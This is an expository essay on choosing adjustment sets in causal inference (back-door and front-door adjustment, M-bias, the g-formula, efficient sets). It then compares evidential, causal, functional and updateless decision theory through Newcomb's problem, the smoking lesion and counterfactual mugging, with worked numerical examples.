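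Adjusting for alcohol gives the right answer in both cases. In the second case, the outcome is independent of drinking given whether the patient took the drug, so P(y | a, z) = P(y | a) and averaging over z changes nothing. But the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for alcohol in that case, because drinking is a descendant of taking the drug. An analyst who followed the criterion would first have to establish the order of events, even though adjusting for alcohol is correct under either order.

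Shpitser and his co-authors give a criterion that accepts every valid set. For a single action, it requires that:

1. Z contains no mediator, no descendant of a mediator, and neither the outcome nor any descendant of it.
2. Z blocks every non-causal path between the action and the outcome.

They proved that this adjustment criterion is complete, meaning that if a set fails it, the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer in at least one model with the same graph. They also proved that removing the action's descendants from any valid set leaves a set that passes the back-door criterion. So if no set passes the back-door criterion, no valid set exists.

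### What bad choices cost

In the earlier drug example, omitting the confounder, severity, made a benefit of 10 percentage points look like a harm of 14, and conditioning on the mediator, fever, hid the benefit altogether.

If the action also works in other ways, conditioning on a mediator removes only part of the effect. Suppose that exercise raises the share of people at a healthy weight from 40% to 60%, that a healthy weight lowers the risk of heart disease by 10 percentage points, and that exercise lowers that risk by another 3 points in other ways. The total effect is 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 points, but comparing people of the same weight would show only 3.

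In practice, it may be unclear whether weight is a mediator. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, points out that weight also affects how easily people exercise, which makes it a confounder for later exercise. If a study records weight and exercise at the same time, the analyst can't separate the two roles. He suggests using weight measured in an earlier round of the study, since later exercise can't have changed it.

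Timing does not protect against the third mistake, which is to condition on a collider that precedes the action. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, uses the example of seat belts in a study of smoking and lung disease. Wearing a seat belt affects neither, but it reflects a person's attitudes to social norms and to health. Suppose that respect for norms makes people less likely to smoke, that caution about health protects their lungs in other ways, and that the two traits are independent. The graph then contains this path:

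smoking ← respect for norms → seat belt ← caution → lung disease

Conditioning on seat-belt use opens the path, which is otherwise blocked. Epidemiologists call the resulting error M-bias because the path forms an M when drawn with the two hidden traits at the top.

Suppose smoking has no effect on lung disease. In an invented population of 1,000 people, some respect norms and some are cautious, with 250 people in each combination of the two traits. Everyone with at least one trait wears a seat belt. Among people who respect norms, 20% smoke, compared with 60% of the rest. Among cautious people, 10% develop lung disease, compared with 30% of the rest.

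| Group | Smokers who fall ill | Non-smokers who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Seat-belt wearers | 35 of 250 (14%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Everyone else | 45 of 150 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The raw comparison is correct. Adjusting for seat belts makes smoking appear to reduce the risk of disease by 0.75 × 4 = 3 percentage points. This happens because a smoker who wears a seat belt probably doesn't do so out of respect for norms, and so is more likely to be cautious about health.

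### Whether to adjust for everything measured beforehand

The statistician Donald Rubin had listed seat-belt use among the variables to adjust for in work on American tobacco litigation. In *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, Rubin (2008) argued that a study without random assignment should be designed to approximate a randomised one. Randomisation tends to balance every variable that precedes the action, so a study that leaves a measured one unbalanced seems to be a poorer approximation. According to Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, Rubin wrote in 2009 that he could think of no credible real case in which he would deliberately allow a substantial imbalance.

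Rubin also argued that Bayesian statistics tells us to condition on everything we observe, and he called leaving out an observed variable "nonscientific ad hockery". Pearl replied that whether to condition depends on the quantity one wants to estimate. Seat-belt use helps predict who smokes, but estimating the average effect of smoking in the whole population doesn't require estimating it separately for people who do and don't wear seat belts. In the seat-belt graph, the overall effect can be computed from the records, but the separate effects can't.

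The statistician Andrew Gelman defended Rubin in a blog post, *Rubinism* (2009). He wrote that conditioning is always relative to a model, and that the model has to encode the information that a variable is an intermediate outcome. This answers the charge that Rubin would adjust for mediators. It also implies that causal knowledge has to come before conditioning, which was much of Pearl's point.

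They also disagreed about how much M-bias matters. Rubin thought it required an improbable balance of influences. Pearl answered that it follows from the arrows, whatever their strengths, although he accepted that a graph with no other source of bias may be rare. Ding and Miratrix worked out the size for linear models in which every variable has variance 1. If a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four arrows along the path, adjusting for the collider produces a bias of

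−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

When all four arrow strengths are 0.3, this bias is about −0.008. Omitting an ordinary confounder with two arrows of strength 0.3 gives a bias of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, about eleven times as large in magnitude, because its formula multiplies two strengths instead of four.

If the two hidden traits are correlated, the raw comparison is biased too. Ding and Miratrix found that adjusting reduces the bias to 71% of its original size when a, b, c and the correlation are all 0.2. They concluded that adjusting is generally better.

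Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the formulas but drew the opposite conclusion. He calculated that the bias adjustment introduces (M-bias) is 21–33% of the confounding bias it is meant to remove when correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and 94–137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. These percentages are too high. Ding and Miratrix's formula gives 20–30% and 69–92%, so M-bias stays smaller than the confounding bias in both ranges, though not by much when the correlations are strong. Pearl's other objection holds up better. In the example with strengths of 0.2, adjusting makes the bias 13% larger if the two hidden traits are negatively correlated.

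Guo and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions about what has been measured. If the records include every relevant variable that precedes the action, adjusting for all of them is valid. Those variables include caution and respect for norms, and adjusting for these traits blocks the path that adjusting for seat-belt use opens, so M-bias appears only when such traits are unmeasured.

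### Causes of the action or of the outcome

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, offer a rule that doesn't require knowing the full graph. The analyst adjusts for every variable that precedes the action and causes the action, the outcome, or both. When estimating the effect of smoking on lung disease, for example, the analyst leaves out seat-belt use because it causes neither.

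The rule assumes that the measured variables contain at least one valid set, even if nobody knows which. Guo and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that exactly cancel. The proof relies on a property of paths between the action and the outcome. If such a path passes through a variable that causes neither, it must contain a collider that also causes neither. The collider blocks the path unless the set includes it or one of its effects, and the rule excludes both.

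Two other common rules need stronger assumptions:

| Adjust for | Guaranteed valid if |
|---|---|
| Every measured variable that precedes the action | That whole set is valid |
| Measured causes of both the action and the outcome | The records include every relevant variable that precedes the action |
| Measured causes of either | Some subset of the measured variables is valid |

Adjusting only for common causes can leave out needed variables. Suppose a hidden trait makes people seek treatment and also raises their blood pressure, which then affects the outcome. Conditioning on blood pressure would block the back-door path, but the common-cause rule omits it because blood pressure doesn't cause treatment. In a worked example from the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, the common-cause rule left back-door paths open, while the other two rules in the table selected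 the same valid set.

VanderWeele later added two qualifications. He leaves out any known instrument, which is a variable that affects the action and has no other connection to the outcome. If some confounder remains hidden, conditioning on an instrument can make the bias worse. In a linear model where the instrument accounts for half the variation in the action, conditioning on it doubles the bias, because the confounder accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. He also includes proxies for hidden common causes, which usually reduce the bias.

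No test of the data can establish that the measured variables include a valid adjustment set. Guo and colleagues note that if they don't, adjusting for causes of the action or the outcome can leave more bias than adjusting for every measured variable.

### Setting a mediator instead of conditioning on it

The controlled direct effect measures what an action does apart from its effect on a mediator. It is the change in the outcome when the action changes while an intervention holds the mediator at a chosen value.

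Conditioning on the mediator can give a very different number if a hidden variable, such as immune strength, affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of whom have a strong immune system that nobody has measured, and it gives a drug to 500 of the 1,000 at random. The drug works only by reducing fever. Without the drug, the fever goes away in 80% of strong patients and 20% of weak ones. With the drug, it goes away in 80% of both. Recovery depends only on immune strength and fever. Strong patients recover 90% of the time if their fever goes away and 70% if it stays, while the rates for weak patients are 50% and 30%.

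| Comparison | Drug | No drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| Patients whose fever went | 70% | 82% | −12 |
| Patients whose fever stayed | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Fever removed in everyone from outside | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Fever kept in everyone from outside | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The controlled direct effect is 0 at both values of fever because the drug works only by reducing fever. Conditioning on fever instead gives −12 points at one value and +12 at the other, because fever is a collider on the path drug → fever ← immune strength → recovery, and selecting patients by fever opens that path. Putting fever into the adjustment formula gives 0.65 × (−12) + 0.35 × 12 = −3.6 points, which is neither the total effect nor the controlled direct effect.

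If the hospital had measured immune strength, it could have estimated the controlled direct effect from its records. Among patients with strong immune systems whose fever went away, 90% recover with or without the drug, and the drug makes no difference in the other three combinations of immune strength and fever either. The hospital can estimate the total effect without adjustment because it assigned the drug at random. The fever was not assigned at random, so estimating the controlled direct effect requires an adjustment set that blocks the back-door paths from the mediator (the fever) to recovery as well as those from the action (the drug).

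### Choosing among valid sets

A graph may allow many valid sets. With unlimited data they all give the same answer, but in a finite sample some estimates are much noisier than others. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, studied linear models. They showed that the variance of the estimated effect, multiplied by the number of cases, approaches

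Var(Y | A, Z) / Var(A | Z)

as the sample grows. The numerator is the variation in the outcome that the action and the set leave unexplained, and the denominator is the variation in the action that the set leaves unexplained. A good set therefore explains a lot about the outcome and as little as possible about the action.

Their recipe for the best set has three steps:

1. List the mediators and the outcome.
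2. Collect all the direct causes of everything on that list.
3. Remove the action, and remove the mediators, the outcome and all their descendants.

This set is valid whenever the graph has a valid set, and no other valid set gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples. It can include a variable that blocks no confounding path and affects the outcome only through a mediator, because that variable still helps explain the outcome.

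Henckel and colleagues checked this on a graph with one confounder, which every valid set must contain, and three optional variables. They drew the strengths of the arrows at random six times. Two of the six models gave these variances:

| Adjust for the confounder and | Model 1 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3.49 | 0.54 |
| Another cause of the outcome | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Another cause of the action | 5.38 | 0.85 |
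| A side effect of the action | 5.31 | 12.34 |
| All three | 1.93 | 7.59 |

The second row is the set from the recipe, and it had the lowest variance in all six models. The third row is the direct causes of the action, a popular choice. This set is always valid if the analyst has measured all of those causes, but in Model 1 it needs almost six times as many cases for the same precision.

In *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation*, Rotnitzky and Smucler (2019) proved that the same set is best when the analyst does not assume linear relationships and estimates the groups' outcomes flexibly. However, the recipe requires records of every variable in the set. In another graph, Henckel and colleagues removed the one variable that the recipe selects and compared two of the remaining options. Adjusting for two other variables was better than adjusting for nothing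 under one choice of arrow strengths (0.75 against 0.97, where lower is better) and worse under another (0.56 against 0.50), so the graph alone does not determine which of the two options to use.

### Several actions in a row

An agent often chooses a sequence of actions, and a variable can be an effect of one action and a confounder for the next. In VanderWeele's example, people exercise or not in each of two years, and the outcome is later heart disease. High weight at the end of the first year makes exercise in the second year less likely and disease more likely. Adjusting for weight hides the benefit of the first year's exercise, but leaving it out confounds the effect of the second year's exercise, so no single adjustment set gives the combined effect of both years.

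In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins solved the problem by adjusting one action at a time, with a result now known as the g-formula. For two actions a₀ and a₁ with a variable L between them, it is

P(y | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_l P(y | a₀, l, a₁) P(l | a₀).

This formula differs from the ordinary adjustment formula only in that it averages over l using P(l | a₀) instead of P(l). Body weight can respond to the first year's exercise and is then held fixed when comparing people who did and did not exercise in the second year.

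Suppose half of the people exercise in the first year, for reasons unrelated to their health. At the end of that year, 20% of those who exercised have a high weight, compared with 60% of those who didn't. In the second year, 25% of the people with a high weight exercise, compared with 75% of the others. The risk of disease is 10% for people who neither have a high weight nor exercise in the second year. A high weight adds 20 percentage points to that risk, and exercise in the second year subtracts 5.

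| Method | Exercise in both years | In neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.5% | 26.4% | −19.8 |
| Ordinary adjustment for weight | 13% | 18% | −5 |
| Robins's formula | 9% | 22% | −13 |

The last row is correct. If everyone exercised in both years, 20% would have a high weight and a 25% risk of disease, and the other 80% would have a 5% risk, for an average of 9%. The formula would still work if a hidden variable, such as a genetic trait, affected both weight and disease, as long as it affected exercise only through weight.

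Rotnitzky and Smucler also give an equivalent method based on weighting. Each person who followed the plan counts in inverse proportion to the probability of their actions, given what came before each one. Someone who exercised in both years despite a high body weight counts 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8 times, and someone who did so with a lower body weight counts 1/(0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 2.7 times. Among 1,000 people, 25 are of the first kind and 300 are of the second. After weighting, they stand for 200 and 800 people, the mix that would exist if everyone exercised.

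For sequences of actions, there may be no single best adjustment set. Rotnitzky and Smucler constructed a graph in which the set that gives the lowest variance depends on the probability distribution of the variables.

### When no valid set is available

Suppose the hospital in the drug example had lost its records of severity. Nothing else in the records blocks the back-door path, so no valid set is available. The effect is still identifiable, because the hospital knows how the drug works. Pearl's front-door adjustment applies when a measured mediator M carries the whole effect of the action, nothing confounds the action with M, and the action itself blocks every back-door path from M to the outcome. The formula is

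P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) P(a′).

Front-door adjustment combines two effects that can be estimated from the records. The first is the drug's effect on fever, which needs no adjustment. The fever went away in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones. The second is the effect of fever on recovery. Its only back-door path is fever ← drug ← severity → recovery, and conditioning on the drug blocks it. Among patients whose fever went away, 63% of the treated and 87% of the untreated recovered. Half of all patients took the drug, so removing everyone's fever would give (63 + 87)/2 = 75% recovery. Among patients whose fever stayed, the rates were 43% and 67%, so recovery would be 55% if everyone's fever stayed.

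Putting the two together:

- Drug: 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 55 = 70%
- No drug: 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 55 = 60%

The difference is the correct +10 points, found without any record of severity. The calculation relies on fever, even though conditioning on fever directly would have given 0, even with severity on record. Fever is still useful if the hospital has the severity records. Rotnitzky and Smucler proved that when a formula using only the action, mediators and outcome exists, adjusting for even the best set does not achieve the lowest variance that the graph allows.

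The front-door formula fails if a hidden variable such as immune strength affects both fever and recovery, or if the drug also affects recovery other than through fever. Shpitser and his co-authors point to algorithms that take any graph and a list of the measured variables, and either return a formula for the effect or establish that none exists. Guo and colleagues list other options, such as using an instrument or several proxies for the hidden confounder, but these need additional assumptions.

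If the effect is not identifiable, the records may still narrow the range of possible values. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 290 took the drug and recovered, and nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have done on it. Recovery if everyone took the drug therefore lies between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, recovery without the drug lies between 36% and 86%, so the effect lies between −57 and +43 points. Such bounds require no assumptions about confounding, but they always include zero.

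Narrower bounds require a judgement about how strong the hidden confounding could be. In *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, Knaeble and Hughes (2025) discuss a study of children in which each extra quarter cup of rice was associated with 15.6% more arsenic in the urine. Adjusting for measured variables such as age changed the figure to 14.3%, and adjusting for unmeasured ones might change it much more. In their method, experts set upper limits on how much of the variation in rice consumption and in arsenic all confounders together could explain, and an algorithm computes the lowest and highest effect compatible with those limits and the data. Knaeble and Hughes take seriously the objection that no causal graph is exactly right, and their method does not need one. But the interval is only as credible as the experts' limits, and it widens as those limits rise.

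## What an agent holds fixed when its own choice is evidence

Adjustment removes the part of the association between an action and an outcome that comes from their common causes. When the action is the agent's own, that part may also give the agent evidence. A woman who decides to smoke may learn from her decision that she probably carries a gene that leads people to smoke, and the gene may have other effects she cares about. Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence should influence her decision. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett traces this dispute to a disagreement about which facts an agent should hold fixed while comparing its options.

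### Two ways to weight the same outcomes

Let K stand for a possible state of the world and V(a, K) for the value to the agent of doing a in that state. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by

Σ_K P(K | a) V(a, K),

and causal decision theory ranks them by

Σ_K P(K) V(a, K).

The evidential formula gives each state the probability it would have if the agent learned that she had done the act a, while the causal formula keeps each state's probability the same whichever act she is considering.

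The causal formula has the same form as back-door adjustment, with K as the adjustment set. To see this, write V(a, K) as the average value of the possible outcomes, Σ_y P(y | a, K) u(y), where u(y) is the value of outcome y. The causal formula becomes

Σ_y u(y) Σ_K P(y | a, K) P(K).

The inner sum is the adjustment formula, which equals P(y | do(a)) if K is a valid adjustment set. The evidential formula reduces to Σ_y u(y) P(y | a), the unadjusted comparison. In the drug example, with severity as K, the causal formula gives the benefit of 10 points and the evidential formula gives the apparent harm of 14 points. Once a doctor has examined the patient and knows how severe the infection is, both formulas give a benefit of 10 points. The theories give different results only when the act is evidence about something relevant that the agent doesn't yet know.

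The causal formula gives good advice only if K contains the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he shouldn't study. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, studying costs him 10, and there are three possibilities:

| State | Probability | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
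|---|---|---|---|
| He passes either way | 30% | 90 | 100 |
| He passes only if he studies | 50% | 90 | 0 |
| He fails either way | 20% | −10 | 0 |

With these three states as K, studying is worth 70 on average and not studying is worth 30. The student used two states, passing and failing. If p is the probability of passing, studying is worth 100p − 10 and not studying is worth 100p, so not studying comes out better whatever p is. This happens because he has held p fixed, even though studying affects it. The online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes more generally that changing the set of states in the causal formula can reverse the ranking of the acts. The evidential formula gives the same answer for both sets, because the probability of passing given that he studies already reflects the benefit of studying.

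K must also include enough factors. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, defined an effective strategy partly in terms of holding the effect's other causes fixed. In 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that each K should specify every factor that is relevant to the outcome and outside the agent's influence. For the student, these might include his talent and the exam's difficulty. In 1981 David Lewis proposed that each K should be a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. The three rows of the student's table are simple dependency hypotheses.

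Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows when the two proposals recommend the same acts. Each state, combined with an act, must determine the chances of the outcomes, and one set of states must subdivide the other. The agent must also have no inside information about how chance events will turn out, such as tomorrow's lottery numbers.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

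| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If the probability of the prediction varies with the act, the expected amounts are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

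Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed, because the choice can't influence it. If p is the probability that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The agent doesn't need to know p to see that taking both is better.

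Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives another argument for taking both boxes, adapted from Nozick. If the agent could see inside the closed box, she would take both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. It seems reasonable for her to do now what she knows she would do with more information.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the setup rewards irrational choices, and that each of these people would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, when doing so can still affect the prediction. They deny that this makes it rational to take one box afterward.

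### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. In the simplest version, smoking has no effect on cancer. Should someone who enjoys smoking avoid it because smokers get cancer more often?

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 30% get cancer. Of the others, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. The agent gains 5 units of utility from smoking and loses 100 from cancer.

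Since 80% of smokers have the lesion, 25% of smokers get cancer (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%), compared with 10% of non-smokers and 17.5% of the whole population.

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 5 − 25 = −20 | −10 |
| Causal value | 5 − 17.5 = −12.5 | −17.5 |

The evidential formula recommends giving up the pleasure of smoking to avoid a risk that giving it up doesn't reduce. This case is much less controversial than Newcomb's problem, and defenders of evidential decision theory usually try to show that their theory doesn't forbid smoking.

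Their best-known reply is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1982. It runs as follows:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving (the "tickle").
2. The agent knows whether she has the craving.
3. An evidential agent conditions on everything she knows before comparing acts.
4. Given the craving, whether she smokes says nothing more about whether she has the lesion.
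5. Smoking is therefore no longer evidence of cancer, and she should smoke if she enjoys it.

Suppose 87.5% of people with the lesion have the craving, compared with 12.5% of those without it. Suppose also that 90% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. This reproduces the smoking rates above. Someone with the craving has an 87.5% chance of having the lesion, so her risk of cancer is about 27% whether or not she smokes. Without the craving, it is about 8% either way. In both cases, the evidential formula now favours smoking by 5, as the causal one does.

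Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the craving lies on the path between the lesion and smoking, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the lesion. An evidential agent that conditions on the craving is in effect adjusting for a confounder, even if it never mentions causes. Some learning agents use the action they were about to take as a similar signal.

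The first two premises are the weak ones. The lesion might influence how people weigh reasons just before they decide, without producing any feeling they could notice. Smoking would then still be evidence of the lesion, even after the agent had taken account of everything she knew about herself.

The records may also not apply to her. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, notes that if everyone followed evidential or causal decision theory, and the lesion affected neither their theory nor their beliefs, it could not affect whether they smoked. The correlation in the records must come at least partly from people who decide in some other way.

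The tickle defence can also change the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor relies only on an inclination that the agent can notice in herself. Once she knows her inclination, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theory favours taking both boxes. The $990,000 figure therefore holds only if the predictor is 99% accurate even given everything she knows about herself.

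### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend argues that conditioning on more variables cannot always reproduce causal reasoning. Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. It seems best to leave it alone, for two reasons:

- Leaving it alone doesn't change the chance that it will work.
- Tampering with it in any way lowers that chance.

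We can model the computer with two settings, U and X, which must match for it to work. If you leave the computer alone, they match 90% of the time, so it works 90% of the time. U is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so if you force X to be either value, the computer works only 50% of the time.

Both reasons are valid under causal decision theory. The agent starts with the probabilities for the undisturbed computer, and leaving the computer alone does not change them.

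Evidential decision theory can't accept both reasons if you might tamper with the computer. The overall probability that the computer works is the average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely you are to perform that act. If there is a 20% chance that you will tamper with it, the overall probability is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Learning that you will leave it alone raises the probability from 82% to 90%, which contradicts the first reason. Conditioning on a confounder doesn't help, because no confounder links your choice to whether the computer works.

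The evidential formula still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 90% is better than 50%, but Vassend objects that this is the wrong reason. He argues that in real cases people often don't have such probabilities and can reach the right decision only by combining the two reasons.

His proof is also weaker than he suggests. He says it requires only that agents' beliefs be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to their own acts, not that agents actually make one. But an assignment that gives probability 1 to leaving the computer alone is consistent with both reasons. The contradiction appears only if the assignment gives tampering a nonzero probability.

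### Three nodes an agent could set

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by setting it from outside and following its effects. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, points out that the designer of an artificial agent could have it set a variable other than the act. She considers setting the agent's action, the physical makeup that produces the action, or the output of the algorithm the agent runs. In each case, the agent keeps its beliefs about everything that doesn't depend on the variable it sets.

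In Newcomb's problem, an agent that imagines changing only its action holds the prediction fixed, so it takes both boxes. If it imagines changing its physical makeup instead, the prediction also changes, provided the predictor scans the agent's brain or circuits. An agent whose makeup leads it to take one box would then find a million dollars in that box. If the agent imagines changing its algorithm's output, the prediction changes if the predictor runs the same algorithm.

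The prisoner's dilemma distinguishes the last two options. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of itself in a distant room, and neither can observe or affect the other.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy |
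|---|---|---|
| Its action | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Its physical makeup | Take one box | Defect |
| The output of its algorithm | Take one box | Cooperate |

The agent's circuits have no effect on the copy's circuits, so an agent that considers changing only its own circuits holds the copy's choice fixed. Defecting is then better whatever the copy does. But both players run the same algorithm, so if the algorithm's output were "cooperate", both would cooperate and each would get 3 instead of the 1 they get when both defect.

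The agent may be unsure whether the other player runs the same algorithm. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that a player running a different algorithm cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3r + 1.5(1 − r), and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Setting the algorithm's output is still different from following evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on any of the three nodes, so an agent that sets any of them would smoke. A commenter on Salamon's post gives a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead. The dot's colour has always matched people's choices, but nothing the agent could set would change it, so the agent should take both boxes.

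### Functional decision theory and impossible suppositions

Salamon's third option came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it timeless decision theory. In 2017 he and Nate Soares presented a successor, functional decision theory. It treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function the agent computes, and recommends the output that would lead to the best results. When the agent considers a different output, it assumes that anything else computing the same function, such as a copy or a predictor's simulation, would produce that output too.

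The difficulty is that a function's output is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function returns "take both boxes", it is impossible for it to return "take one box". On Stalnaker's analysis of conditionals, which resembles Lewis's, a conditional is automatically true if its antecedent holds in no possible world. It is then true that if the function had returned "take one box", the box would have contained a million dollars, and also true that if it had returned "take one box", the box would have been empty.

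A theory of such conditionals would have to specify which other mathematical facts stay fixed. Suppose one program computes a × (b + c) and another computes a × b + a × c. With a = 2, b = 2 and c = 3, both return 10. If the first had returned 12, the second would also have returned 12 if we hold fixed the law that the two expressions are always equal, but it would still have returned 10 if we hold fixed its own steps, which add 4 and 6. Functional decision theory has to hold the equality fixed when it reasons about a predictor's simulation, but it has no general rule for when to do so.

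In simple problems, one can avoid the question as Salamon does, by drawing a graph with a node for the algorithm's output and arrows to everything that depends on it. Whoever draws the graph must then decide which systems run the same algorithm. In the discussion of her post, one commenter objected that it can be impossible to tell whether two programs always give the same results. He preferred to compare the physical processes in the two machines directly. His approach would not require a separate realm of mathematical objects, but one would still need to say how similar two processes must be before a change in one implies a change in the other.

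An agent using causal decision theory avoids this problem because it supposes only that it acts differently. But it then has to treat its act as independent of a simulation that computes the same thing.

### Whether to hold fixed what the agent has seen

Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging problem in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

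Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should refuse to pay. She has seen that the coin landed tails, so paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. The agent follows the policy that would have been best before she saw the coin, so she doesn't hold the result of the toss fixed, even though she knows it and can't affect it. Barnett defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory in which the agent also doesn't condition on some observations. He acknowledges that this is counterintuitive but argues that it is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. If others can predict that an agent will reconsider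 a promise once it has received the benefit, they have no reason to trust the promise.

Causal decision theorists can explain much of the appeal of paying. Before the toss, an agent who could bind herself to pay would do so, because this would affect the prediction. But if she has not bound herself and sees tails, causal decision theorists think she should keep her money.

An agent that ignores observations also has to decide which ones to ignore, and the original case doesn't settle that. Suppose that before meeting anyone, she was equally likely to meet the predictor described above or a second one. The second also tosses a coin and pays $10,000 on heads, but only to people who would refuse to pay the first predictor. A policy of paying is now worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. She should therefore refuse to pay the first predictor if she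 ignores both which predictor she has met and how the coin landed, but she should pay if she ignores only the coin.

In a harder version, the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. An agent that has calculated the digit would have to give weight to a situation in which arithmetic came out differently. This raises the same difficulty as the function that returns an impossible output.

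### When an act is evidence about the past or the laws

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes can at least turn out well if the predictor made a mistake. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed constructs a case in which causal decision theory recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose. Kment gives a version in which the agent is sure that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each choice is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

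| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't influence yesterday or the laws, so causal decision theory holds the probability of P fixed at some value p. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9. But P must be false if she raises her arm, so she loses $1, and true if she keeps it down, so she wins $1. Raising her arm looks better because the calculation includes two cases that can't happen, raising it when P is true and keeping it down when P is false.

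In another of Ahmed's cases, the agent is confident that a deterministic theory L states the true laws of nature. She can assert L or deny it, and she wants only to say something true. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, the past would have been the same until a small miracle led her to do so. L would then have been false, and her denial true. Suppose instead that L is true and she denies it. If she had asserted it, a similar miracle would have made L false, so her assertion would have been false. On this account, denying L is therefore at least as good as asserting it, however confident she is that L is true.

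Dorr responds by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. This gives the right answers in both cases, but Kment describes a third in which it fails. The bet is now on whether yesterday's actual state, combined with whatever the laws are, guarantees that the agent keeps her arm down. If the laws stay the same when she imagines acting differently, the answer also stays the same, and she again takes the losing bet.

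A causal decision theorist could also deny that someone whose acts are already settled has a choice to make. But according to the abstract of Ahmed's 2013 paper on PhilArchive, the only defense of the theory entails incompatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can't both be true. Ahmed takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

Kment's own solution combines the two theories. The agent first considers all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She then evaluates each act on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. The value of an act a is

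w × E(a) + (1 − w) × C(a).

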